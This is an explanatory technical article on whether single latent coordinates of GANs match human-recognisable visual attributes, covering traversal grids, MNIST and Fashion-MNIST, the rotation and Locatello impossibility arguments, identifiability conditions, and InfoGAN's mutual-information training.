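# Do single latent coordinates of a GAN correspond to visual attributes people recognise?

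## Latent coordinates, traversals and the two image datasets

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them, the generator, can turn a list of random numbers into an image resembling those in a given collection. The list is the latent vector, written $z$, and each number in it is a latent coordinate. After training, a researcher can change one coordinate, hold the others fixed and see how the image changes. Sometimes the change is in a visual property that a person can name, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit's strokes or the length of a sleeve. Such a property is an attribute. A latent vector is disentangled if each coordinate controls one attribute; otherwise, it is entangled.

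Some single coordinates of some GANs correspond to attributes people recognise, usually because researchers changed the training to produce the match or searched for it in a trained generator. Ordinary training does not guarantee a match. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a GAN whose training keeps chosen coordinates readable from the image. The paper pointed out that the standard set-up does not restrict how the generator uses its random input. Single coordinates may therefore match nothing a person would name.

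### The generator, the discriminator and the latent vector

The method dates from 2014, when Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the two networks to a team of counterfeiters and the police. The generator $G$ takes a latent vector and returns an image $G(z)$. The other network, the discriminator $D$, takes an image $x$ and returns a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the image came from the training collection and not from the generator. Training sets the two against each other over a single quantity:

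$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first average runs over real images, the second over latent vectors. The quantity is large when the discriminator scores real images near 1 and generated images near 0, and it falls as the generator's images score higher. In practice, training alternates between the networks. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues adjusted the discriminator once on a batch of real and generated images, then adjusted the generator once on fresh latent vectors, and repeated this many times. They also proved that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the generator does best when its images have the same distribution as the training images. The discriminator then returns 1/2 for every image, and the quantity equals $-\log 4$.

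Many later GANs use a different objective. *Generative adversarial learning with optimal input dimension and its adaptive generator architecture* (Tan, Zhou and Lin, 2024), for example, drops the logarithms and compares the discriminator's average score on real images with its average score on generated ones. The generator and discriminator keep the same roles, and neither version of the objective contains a term for any individual coordinate of $z$.

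The symbol $p_z$ stands for the prior, the fixed distribution from which latent vectors are drawn. Each coordinate is drawn independently from the same distribution, usually a Gaussian (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1) or a uniform distribution over an interval such as −1 to 1. No coordinate means anything until the generator has been trained. The engineer also chooses the length of the vector, which can easily exceed the number of attributes the images have. Tan and colleagues started with 64 coordinates for images of digits. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, used a digit generator with 128 and judged it too hard to find 128 different interpretable changes in such simple images.

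### Making and reading a traversal

The usual way to find out what a coordinate does is a traversal, a row of images in which one coordinate changes in steps while the rest stay fixed. The procedure is short:

1. Draw a latent vector $z$ from the prior.
2. Choose a coordinate, number $i$.
3. Replace its value with each of several evenly spaced values in turn, for instance −2, −1.5, −1 and so on up to 2, leaving every other coordinate as drawn.
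4. Run the generator on each of the resulting vectors and lay the nine images side by side.
5. Draw a new latent vector, repeat with the same $i$ and the same values, and put the new row under the old one.
6. Look for a change that all the rows share.

The image in row $r$ and column $k$ is $G\big(z^{(r)} + (t_k - z^{(r)}_i)\,e_i\big)$. Here $z^{(r)}$ is the latent vector drawn for that row, $t_k$ is the value of coordinate $i$ in column $k$, and $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else.

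The repetition in step 5 matters because a single row cannot show whether a coordinate has the same effect on every image. If a 7 grows thicker as the coordinate rises, the coordinate might thicken digits in general or only near that particular 7. In the next row, it might bend a 3 into an 8. *InfoGAN* set the layout that many later papers follow, with the coordinate varying from left to right and a different random starting vector in each row. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) defines a change to the latent vector as global if it produces the same variation in meaning in all generated images. A grid of five or ten rows shows only a sample of those images, so it can refute a claim that a change is global more firmly than it can establish one.

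Researchers also choose the range of values. About 95 per cent of draws from a standard Gaussian fall between −2 and 2, so a traversal over that interval uses values that were common in training. Chen and colleagues deliberately used the same interval for coordinates that had only taken values between −1 and 1 in training, to test whether the effect continued outside that range. Voynov and Babenko shifted latent vectors by amounts from −8 to 8. Wide ranges make faint effects easier to see, but the images at the ends come from latent vectors that the generator almost never received in training, so oddities in them may be poor evidence about its normal output.

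If nothing changes along a row, the generator may be ignoring that coordinate, or the whole generator may have failed. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) lists mode collapse, in which the network produces the same output whatever its input, among the standard failures of GAN training. If the unchanging rows of a grid also look like one another, the problem is with the whole generator rather than a single coordinate.

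### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who look at a good traversal tend to conclude that some coordinate tracks an attribute, that every coordinate does, or that a coordinate changes its attribute and nothing else. These three conclusions need quite different evidence.

One convincing grid is enough to show that some coordinate tracks an attribute. This is also the easiest result to get, because a researcher with dozens of coordinates can look through all the grids and print the best. Tan and colleagues show two chosen coordinates for each image dataset, which they describe as thickness and inclination for digits, and fabric quantity and clothing style for garments. The pictures are evidence about only those four coordinates.

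The claim that every coordinate tracks an attribute is much stronger, and it can fail even when training has worked well. *IB-GAN* (2025) describes a GAN with a compressed layer of ten coordinates between the random input and the image. The GAN was trained on dSprites, a synthetic dataset of simple shapes that vary in position, size and rotation. Five of the ten coordinates track rotation, shape, vertical position, horizontal position and scale, and the other five change nothing. This is about as good a result as one could hope for on this dataset, since each attribute has a coordinate.

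*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) splits the belief that a coordinate changes one attribute *and nothing else* into two parts, consistency and restrictiveness. A coordinate is consistent with thickness if fixing the coordinate fixes the thickness, whatever the other coordinates do. It is restrictive if moving it alters only thickness. In a traversal grid, the coordinate has the same value in every image of a column, so consistency requires the strokes to be equally thick all the way down. Along a row only the coordinate varies, so restrictiveness requires the slant, width and digit itself to stay the same. A coordinate that sets the thickness exactly but also tilts the digit is consistent but not restrictive. One that alters only thickness is restrictive, but it is not consistent if several other coordinates also alter thickness.

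*Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) uses two related terms, modular and compact. A representation is modular if each coordinate carries information about at most one attribute, and compact if each attribute sits in only one or a few coordinates. A representation that spread thickness over twenty coordinates, none of which affected anything else, would be modular but not compact. Someone looking through the traversals would see thickness change slightly in each of the twenty, and might well conclude that the GAN had no thickness coordinate.

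Whether a coordinate changes one attribute and nothing else depends on how one defines the attributes. Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *Morpho-MNIST* when measuring the width of a digit. An upright box drawn around a leaning digit gets wider as the digit leans further, so a coordinate that controlled only slant would appear to control width too. They fitted a slanted parallelogram instead, which largely removed the overlap between the two measurements.

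### Coordinates and directions

A latent direction is a fixed combination of coordinates that change together. To traverse a direction $h$, a researcher generates $G(z + s\,h)$ for a range of step sizes $s$. Changing one coordinate is the special case in which $h$ has a single non-zero entry. A vector of 128 numbers has 128 coordinates but infinitely many directions, so an attribute may well correspond to a direction without corresponding to any single coordinate.

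Suppose, for example, that moving along the direction $h = 0.6\,e_3 + 0.8\,e_{17}$ only thickens a digit's strokes, and that moving along the perpendicular direction $h' = 0.8\,e_3 - 0.6\,e_{17}$ only makes the digit lean more. Since $e_3 = 0.6\,h + 0.8\,h'$, raising the third coordinate by one unit moves the latent vector 0.6 units towards thicker strokes and 0.8 units towards a stronger lean. Traversals of coordinates 3 and 17 would both look entangled, even though thickness and slant each have their own direction.

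Voynov and Babenko asked eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision to look at traversals and judge whether each direction acts consistently for different $z$ and whether it affects a single factor that is easy to interpret. An assessor gave a direction a mark of 1 only if it met both criteria. For a GAN trained on handwritten digits, the average mark was 0.00 for single coordinates and 0.47 for directions that an algorithm had found in the same generator. In BigGAN, a much larger generator of photographs, single coordinates scored 0.66. A poor result for the coordinates of one GAN therefore does not imply a poor result for other directions in that GAN or for the coordinates of another.

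It is sometimes unclear which of the two a paper has traversed. Tan and colleagues multiply the random vector $z$ by a learned matrix $B$ before passing it to the rest of the generator, and the "input variables" they traverse are components of the product $Bz$. The later layers receive each component as a single coordinate, but it is a weighted sum that can involve all 64 random numbers in $z$. Multiplying by $B$ also changes the scale of the values, so the interval from −2 to 2 may not cover the usual 95 per cent of them.

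### MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Much of the evidence on small GANs comes from two datasets, each with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The images are greyscale and measure 28 by 28 pixels. Generating many images of this size takes little compute, and a person can view a whole grid of them at a glance.

MNIST contains handwritten digits from 0 to 9. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced its images to NIST, a larger collection with one part written by 2,000 US Census Bureau employees and the other by 500 high-school students. The makers of MNIST mixed digits from both groups. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, using grey levels to smooth the jagged edges, and placed its centre of gravity at the middle of a 28-by-28 frame.

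This preparation determines which attributes a GAN could learn. It removes nearly all variation in position, because it centres every digit, and most of the variation in height. Stroke thickness still varies, and Castro and colleagues give three reasons: people used different pens, they pressed with different force, and the scaling step enlarged some digits more than others. Because of this scaling, thickness in MNIST partly reflects how large the person originally wrote. Slant also still varies, so much that designers of character-recognition systems commonly straighten digits before classifying them.

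Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built Fashion-MNIST, a replacement for MNIST, from the catalogue of the online retailer Zalando. Its ten classes are T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandals, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boots, with 7,000 products in each. They left out white products, which barely stand out from the catalogue's pale background. They took the front-view thumbnail of each remaining product, trimmed the background, shrank the longest edge to 28 pixels, sharpened the result, centred it, inverted the brightness and converted it to grey. As a result, a coat and an ankle boot fill the same frame, the images have no colour, and dark fabric appears as light pixels on a dark background. Sleeve length, outline, shade and some coarse patterns remain visible.

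Neither dataset has labels for attributes such as the slant of a digit or the length of a sleeve. Each MNIST image is labelled only with its digit, and each Fashion-MNIST image only with one silhouette code, which Zalando's fashion experts assigned by hand and a separate team reviewed. These class labels do not always help to settle what a traversal shows. If a sleeve lengthens until a T-shirt becomes a pullover, one viewer may report a change of sleeve length and another a change of garment.

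Researchers therefore have to judge attributes by eye or compute them from the pixels. Computation works well for digits. Castro and colleagues, for instance, estimate thickness from the distance between the middle of a stroke and its edge, whereas earlier work had mostly judged it by eye. Garment attributes are harder to compute. Counting the pixels that differ from the background could approximate "fabric quantity", but "clothing style" has no obvious formula, and Tan and colleagues judge both by eye.

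## Why ordinary GAN training does not tie attributes to coordinates

Ordinary GAN training scores a generator only on the images it produces. Two generators that produce the same images with the same frequencies get the same score, even if one has a coordinate for stroke thickness and the other spreads thickness over all its coordinates. With a Gaussian prior, rotating the latent vector turns the first generator into the second.

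### The rotation argument

Suppose that $z$ has $d$ coordinates, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. Its density is proportional to $\exp(-\|z\|^2/2)$, so it depends only on how far $z$ lies from the origin. A rotation $R$ changes no distances from the origin, and $Rz$ therefore has the same distribution as $z$. Now take any trained generator $G$ and define a second one by $G_R(z) = G(Rz)$. For every discriminator $D$,

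$$\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G_R(z)))] = \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

because both averages run over the same distribution of images. The rest of the training objective involves only real images, so $G$ and $G_R$ tie exactly. More training data cannot separate them, since they agree on the entire distribution of images and not just on a sample.

The rotated generator $G_R$ is no more complicated than the original. A typical generator begins by multiplying $z$ by a weight matrix $W$. Since $W(Rz) = (WR)z$, replacing $W$ with $WR$ gives $G_R$ without adding layers or weights. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) makes the same observation about variational autoencoders (VAEs), which train a decoder from latent vectors to images and an encoder from images to latent vectors. The problem is older than neural networks. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) notes that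 even linear models with Gaussian latent variables have it.

Consider a generator of digits with two coordinates, where

$$\text{thickness} = 3 + z_1 \text{ pixels}, \qquad \text{slant} = 10\,z_2 \text{ degrees}.$$

Each coordinate controls one attribute. Rotating the latent vector by 45 degrees replaces $z_1$ with $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2$ with $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives

$$\text{thickness} \approx 3 + 0.71\,z_1 - 0.71\,z_2, \qquad \text{slant} \approx 7.1\,z_1 + 7.1\,z_2.$$

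In the rotated generator, a one-unit change in either coordinate changes thickness by about 0.71 pixels and slant by about 7.1 degrees. As $z_1$ goes from −2 to 2 with $z_2 = 0$, the original generator thickens an upright digit from 1 pixel to 5, while the rotated one thickens it from 1.6 pixels to 4.4 and tilts it from −14 degrees to 14. Yet the two generators produce identical collections of images, in which thickness averages 3 pixels with a standard deviation of 1, slant averages 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and the two attributes are independent.

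The rotated generator still has a direction that controls thickness. Raising $z_1$ by 0.71 and lowering $z_2$ by 0.71 thickens the strokes by one pixel without changing the slant. Such a rotation could explain why Voynov and Babenko's assessors could interpret many computed directions in a digit generator but not its single coordinates.

The choice of 45 degrees was arbitrary. After a rotation of 10 degrees, one unit of $z_1$ changes thickness by 0.98 pixels and slant by 1.7 degrees, and most viewers would probably accept it as a thickness coordinate. If every angle were equally likely, a two-coordinate generator would be within 10 degrees of an exact match between coordinates and attributes about 22 per cent of the time. *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders* (2021) reports that a favourable random start can align a two-dimensional latent space,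 but that this is far less likely in higher dimensions, which have many more axes of rotation. With 64 coordinates and a random rotation, one unit of a typical coordinate would change thickness by only about an eighth of a pixel and would also slightly change everything else.

### Theorem 1: the same problem with other priors

A uniform prior avoids the problem for linear models, but not for GANs, whose generators are nonlinear. If two coordinates are uniform between −1 and 1, the latent vectors fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation pushes the corners of the square outside it, so the rotated vectors no longer follow the prior. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) explain in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* that independent factors can be recovered from a linear mixture if they are sufficiently non-Gaussian. With a nonlinear generator, however, a nonlinear change of coordinates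 can mix the factors while keeping the vectors uniformly distributed over the square.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that such a change always exists. Their Theorem 1 concerns any latent vector $z$ with more than one coordinate whose density factorises, $p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i)$, meaning that the coordinates are independent. For every such prior there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$, from the set of possible latent vectors onto itself, with two properties:

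- $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$.
- $\partial f_i(u)/\partial u_j \neq 0$ for every $i$ and $j$ and almost every $u$, so that changing any one input coordinate changes every output coordinate.

The proof converts the prior into a Gaussian, rotates it and converts it back:

1. Apply to each coordinate its own cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of drawing a smaller value. Call this step $g$. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
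2. Apply the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function to each coordinate. Call this step $h$. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ that has no zero entries. The distribution stays the same, but every coordinate now depends on all the others.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original prior.

Altogether, $f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g$. Every step except the third treats the coordinates separately, so the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$ is $A_{ij}$ times factors that are not zero. To show that suitable matrices exist, Locatello and colleagues take $A = I - 2vv^{\top}$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1 with $v_1 = \sqrt{\alpha}$ and all its other entries equal. Each $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix, hence an infinite family. (The matrix is a reflection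 rather than a rotation, which makes no difference to the argument.)

With the uniform square and the 45-degree rotation from the digit example, $f$ leaves (0, 0) in place and sends (0.5, 0) to about (0.37, 0.37), so moving the first coordinate alone by 0.5 moves both of the original coordinates. $f$ also sends (0.99, 0.99) to about (0, 0.9997), just inside the edge of the square, whereas an ordinary rotation would send it outside the square, to (0, 1.40).

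If each coordinate of $z$ controls one attribute in a generator $G$, then $G(f(z))$ produces the same images equally often, but every coordinate affects every attribute. The theorem covers the usual GAN priors because their coordinates are drawn independently. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for priors with dependent coordinates, but did not prove one.

With a Gaussian prior, the generator can absorb the rotation into its first matrix without extra capacity, but with a uniform prior, $f$ is curved and the network needs enough flexibility to reproduce it. The entangled version might therefore be harder for a small generator to learn, although the disentangled version might equally be harder. The theorem is about which functions exist, not how easily a particular network can represent them.

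### What can still favour one solution

The theorem shows that two generators can match the images equally well, so something other than the images determines which one training reaches. It does not prove that GAN coordinates are always entangled. Locatello and colleagues wrote that the result "does not necessarily mean it is an impossible endeavour in practice", because real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) add in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution. Under the theorem, though, the preference for that solution must come from something other than the images, and it must suit the dataset.

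The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, is one thing that could tie attributes to coordinates. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, proved that stochastic gradient descent is rotation-equivariant, which means that if the axes of a problem are rotated, the whole course of training rotates with them. Suppose a generator's first-layer weights are drawn independently from one Gaussian distribution and its prior is also Gaussian. Rotated starting weights are then as likely as the originals, and so are rotated batches of latent vectors. Stochastic gradient descent is therefore no more likely to produce a generator with thickness on a single coordinate than the same generator rotated to any other angle.

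This reasoning fails for Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight according to that weight's past gradients. Adam squares each gradient entry separately, and squaring the entries before a rotation gives a different result from squaring them after it. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested the effect of this in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Transformers contain pairs of matrices that affect the output only through their product, which stays the same when both matrices are rotated together. Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed at the start only by such rotations. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and their products differed by 56 per cent by the end of training. Adam could therefore favour some latent axes over others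 in a GAN too, but these experiments did not involve GANs, and a favoured axis need not match anything a person would name.

Architecture also matters. If a generator feeds some coordinates into its first layer and others into later layers, changing one matrix is not enough to compensate for a rotation that mixes the two groups. The same assessors could interpret many single coordinates of BigGAN, which suggests that something in its design, training or data favoured coordinates. Engineers can also favour coordinates deliberately, by training chosen ones to be predictable from the image, as InfoGAN does, or by penalising coordinates whose effects on the image overlap.

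### Random seeds and choosing models without labels

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, all VAEs, not GANs, to see how often existing methods find the disentangled solution. They tested six training methods meant to encourage disentanglement, with six penalty strengths for each method, on seven datasets with known attributes. They ran each combination with 50 random seeds, which fix the starting weights and other random choices in training. Every model had ten latent coordinates and the same architecture and optimiser.

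The choice of method explained on average 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed. In many cases, a run with a poor setting scored higher than one with a good setting because of its seed. A single attractive set of traversals is therefore weak evidence about a training method, because another seed might not have produced it.

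Someone with labels for the attributes can use them to pick the best training runs. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify those runs without labels. Quantities available from training, such as the error in reconstructing images, had no consistent relation to disentanglement. They also took the best-scoring settings from one dataset and reused them on another. The resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in 59.3 per cent of trials when both datasets used the same disentanglement score, and in 54.9 per cent when the score changed too. When only the random seed changed, the figure was 80.7 per cent. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the study, extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusion.

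These percentages do not carry over to GANs, because VAEs have a constraint that can favour particular latent axes, and ordinary GANs lack it. A VAE's encoder usually describes each image by a Gaussian with a separate variance for each coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. According to *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020), this breaks the rotational symmetry unless all the variances are equal. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) tested how much the restriction matters by replacing the encoder's Gaussian with a more flexible distribution and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. They measured the mutual information gap (MIG), a 0-to-1 score of how much more information the most informative coordinate carries about an attribute than the next one does. Averaged over ten seeds, the MIG fell from 0.11 to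 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3DShapes, a dataset of simple rendered scenes. An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so the seed could well matter more there than in the VAE experiment.

The encoder's tie-breaking also makes it possible to choose good VAEs without labels. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, reasoned that disentangled VAEs trained on the same data should learn the same coordinates, apart from their order and sign, while entangled ones should each be entangled differently. They trained models with the same settings and different seeds, compared their coordinates, and gave high scores to models whose coordinates clearly matched those of the others one-to-one. Across 5,400 VAEs, this worked about as well as methods that use labels.

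*InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2019) applied the earlier method to 76 GANs trained on dSprites and found its ranking almost unrelated to the label-based scores. The paper's own method treats the latent coordinates of each GAN as if they were the true attributes, measures how well every other GAN recovers them, and picks the GAN that agrees best with the rest. The GANs it picked had an average MIG of 0.45, against 0.30 for those picked by the main version of the earlier method. This is good evidence that label-free selection can work for GANs with extra training tasks that push their coordinates towards distinct, recognisable effects, as all 76 had. But agreement between models is informative only if training tends towards one solution. If an ordinary GAN can end up at any rotation of its latent coordinates, two good runs would agree only by chance.

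### Assumptions that restore unique coordinates

Since 2019, much of the work responding to Theorem 1 has set out the conditions that must be added to avoid its conclusion. A model is identifiable, in the sense needed here, if any two versions that produce the same distribution of images must have the same coordinates, apart from their order and a separate rescaling of each. Some papers also use the word for weaker guarantees that still allow a rotation, but these would not help with traversals. The usual GAN objective enforces none of the conditions below.

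One group of results uses information beyond the images. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, each image comes with an observed extra variable, such as a label or a time, and the distribution of the latent coordinates has to change with that variable. Giving a GAN the digit's class while drawing $z$ from the same prior for every class would not meet this condition. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) calls this approach a central way to restore identifiability, and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses known domains, or sources of data, as the extra variable. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) instead uses pairs of images that share some attributes and differ in others. Two images of one digit at different slants would be an example, but MNIST does not come in such pairs.

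A second group restricts how the coordinates may change the image. These restrictions can be expressed through the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. Horan and colleagues assume local isometry, $J^{\top}J = I$, which means that a small step in the latent space changes the image by the same amount whatever its direction. They proved that local isometry and sufficiently non-Gaussian factors are together enough to recover the factors from unlabelled images. The non-Gaussian assumption is necessary because a rotation $R$ of the latent coordinates preserves isometry: $(JR)^{\top}(JR) = R^{\top}J^{\top}JR = I$. They also built eight sets of realistic images, each varying in two known factors, such as a cat's pose and fur colour. A method based on their theorem recovered the factors in all eight, while standard autoencoders did no better than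 a simple linear method.

Apart from some technical conditions, Simon and colleagues require only that different coordinates change the image in perpendicular directions, by any amounts. In the digit example, let $a$ and $b$ be the pixel changes caused by one unit of thickness and one unit of slant, and suppose they are perpendicular. After the 45-degree rotation, the two coordinates change the image by $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt{2}$. The inner product of these changes is $(\|b\|^2 - \|a\|^2)/2$, so they are no longer perpendicular unless thickness and slant alter the pixels by the same amount. In that case the rotation would still be undetectable under a Gaussian prior, which the theorem rules out by allowing at most one Gaussian factor.

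Simon and colleagues' second theorem replaces the independence assumption with the requirement that the factors have bounded ranges and that every combination of values can occur. In their example of a ball on a rectangular field, the horizontal and vertical coordinates meet this requirement because every horizontal position can occur with every vertical one. Distance and angle from the centre also have perpendicular effects on the ball's position, but they fail the requirement because the largest distances occur only at the angles of the corners. Among 720 models trained on artificial data, those without the perpendicularity constraint consistently failed to recover the factors, and adding it brought large improvements, often to nearly perfect recovery. These findings are compatible with the impossibility result, Theorem 1, because they concern a restricted class of generators and Theorem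 1 is about arbitrary ones, although Simon and colleagues present them as a challenge to it.

A third group looks at which pixels each coordinate affects. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, begin with the strictest case, in which no pixel depends on more than one factor. They then allow two factors to affect some of the same pixels, provided that neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's and the learned generator's Jacobian has no more non-zero entries than the true generator's. Their results do not require the factors to be statistically independent. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) relies on anchor features, which are observed variables that depend on only one factor. In an image, an anchor would be a pixel that depends only on, say, sleeve length.

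*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) addresses the Gaussian case, starting from a representation that is correct except for an unknown rotation. A factor's dependency footprint is the set of observed variables it affects. Mixing two factors gives each mixture the union of their footprints, barring exact cancellations. If no two factors have the same footprint, the rotation that leaves the fewest dependencies recovers every factor up to order and sign, even if footprints overlap or one contains another.

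MNIST probably fails even this mild condition. A factor's footprint includes every pixel it affects in any image, and across all ten digits, thickness and slant would each alter almost every pixel that a stroke can reach. Sleeve length and neckline shape in Fashion-MNIST are better candidates because they mostly affect different parts of the image.

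## InfoGAN: training chosen coordinates to stay readable from the image

In addition to the usual GAN objective, InfoGAN trains the generator so that another network can work out the values of a few chosen coordinates from the generated image. Chen and colleagues split the generator's input into unstructured noise, which they still write $z$, and a latent code $c$, which is a short list of variables $c_1, \ldots, c_L$ with independent priors. The generator turns both into an image $G(z,c)$.

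The split alone guarantees nothing, because a generator can produce the same distribution of images for every value of $c$ and take all its variety from $z$. InfoGAN therefore rewards the generator for the mutual information between the code and the image:

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda\, I(c; G(z,c))$$

Here $V(D,G)$ is the ordinary GAN objective and $\lambda$ is the weight on the reward. The mutual information is $I(c;x) = H(c) - H(c \mid x)$, where the entropy $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about the code before seeing the image $x$, and $H(c \mid x)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. If the code has no effect on the image, the mutual information is 0. For a code with ten equally likely values, the maximum is $H(c) = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$, reached when every image is enough to identify the code's value with certainty.

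### A lower bound that a network can compute

Calculating $I(c;x)$ exactly requires $P(c \mid x)$, the probability of each code value given an image, and a deep generator provides no formula for it. Chen and colleagues approximate it with an auxiliary network, $Q(c \mid x)$. Writing the mutual information in terms of $P$ and then bringing in $Q$ gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
I(c;x) &= H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c|x)}[\log P(c' \mid x)] \\
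&= H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x)) + \mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c|x)}[\log Q(c' \mid x)]\big] \\
&\geq H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c|x)}[\log Q(c' \mid x)].
\end{aligned}
$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound on the total. The bound is exact when $Q$ equals $P$, because the divergence is then zero.

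The last line still calls for codes sampled from the unknown $P(c \mid x)$. But a program that first draws a code and then generates an image from it already produces pairs with the right joint distribution. The bound therefore simplifies to

$$L_I(G,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(c),\; x \sim G(z,c)}[\log Q(c \mid x)] + H(c) \;\leq\; I(c; G(z,c)).$$

The prior on the code is fixed, so $H(c)$ is constant, and raising $L_I$ means training $Q$ to guess the code and the generator to make it easy to guess. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) therefore interprets the term as the error in reconstructing the code. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, compare InfoGAN with autoencoders. An autoencoder turns an image into a code and reconstructs the image, while InfoGAN turns a code into an image and reconstructs the code. They point out that reconstructing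 the code never uses a real image, so this alone would teach the generator nothing about the dataset. The generator learns about the dataset through the discriminator.

### One training step

For MNIST, Chen and colleagues used 62 noise variables, a ten-way code $c_1$ and two continuous codes, $c_2$ and $c_3$, each uniform between −1 and 1. The ten-way code takes up ten inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0, so the generator receives 74 numbers. A training step then goes as follows:

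1. Draw a batch of real digits. Draw noise and codes for a batch of generated ones, and keep a record of the codes.
2. Run the generator on the 74 numbers for each image.
3. Adjust the discriminator to score the real digits higher and the generated ones lower.
4. Run $Q$ on the generated images. It shares most of the discriminator's layers and has its own final ones, which output ten probabilities for $c_1$ and a mean and standard deviation for each of $c_2$ and $c_3$.
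5. Compare these outputs with the recorded codes to get $\log Q(c \mid x)$, and adjust $Q$ to raise it.
6. Adjust the generator to raise the discriminator's scores and, with weight $\lambda$, to raise $\log Q(c \mid x)$ as well.

Suppose $c_2$ was 0.5 for some image. If $Q$ outputs a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of the Gaussian density at 0.5 is 0.88. With a mean of 0.1 and the same standard deviation, it is −6.62. Keeping the mean at 0.1 but widening the standard deviation to 0.4 raises it to −0.50, so $Q$ does best when its standard deviation matches the typical size of its errors. In step 6, the gradient passes through $Q$ into the pixels and from there into the generator's weights. The update therefore adjusts the generator to make $c_2$ easier to read from the image.

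$Q$ shares layers with the discriminator, so it adds negligible computation. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for categorical codes and usually chose a smaller value for continuous codes, because the term for continuous codes can otherwise outweigh the GAN objective.

### What the codes did on MNIST

Chen and colleagues first trained a version with only the ten-way code. $L_I$ quickly rose to about 2.30, which is approximately $\ln 10$, the maximum possible mutual information. Since $L_I$ is a lower bound on the mutual information, the code had become fully readable from the generated images.

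Changing $c_1$ in the full model switched the digit most of the time, though one grid shows a 7 in the category for 9. When Chen and colleagues matched each of the ten categories to a digit, $Q$ classified MNIST images with an error of 5 per cent, although training had used no labels. This low error is better evidence of what the code means than the bound is. The bound could also reach 2.30 if the generator used $c_1$ to choose among ten degrees of slant, but the code would then be useless for classifying digits. The choice of a categorical code probably helped, because it suits the abrupt differences between digit shapes better than gradual differences in slant.

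Chen and colleagues ideally wanted one continuous code for the digit's angle and another for the thickness of its stroke. They reported that $c_2$ controls rotation, but $c_3$ controls width. Their grids vary the codes from −2 to 2, twice the range used in training, and the digits still change smoothly and remain legible. As either code changes, the generator also adjusts details such as thickness and stroke style. Chen and colleagues considered this remarkable because it keeps the digits looking natural, but it also means that neither code changes only one attribute.

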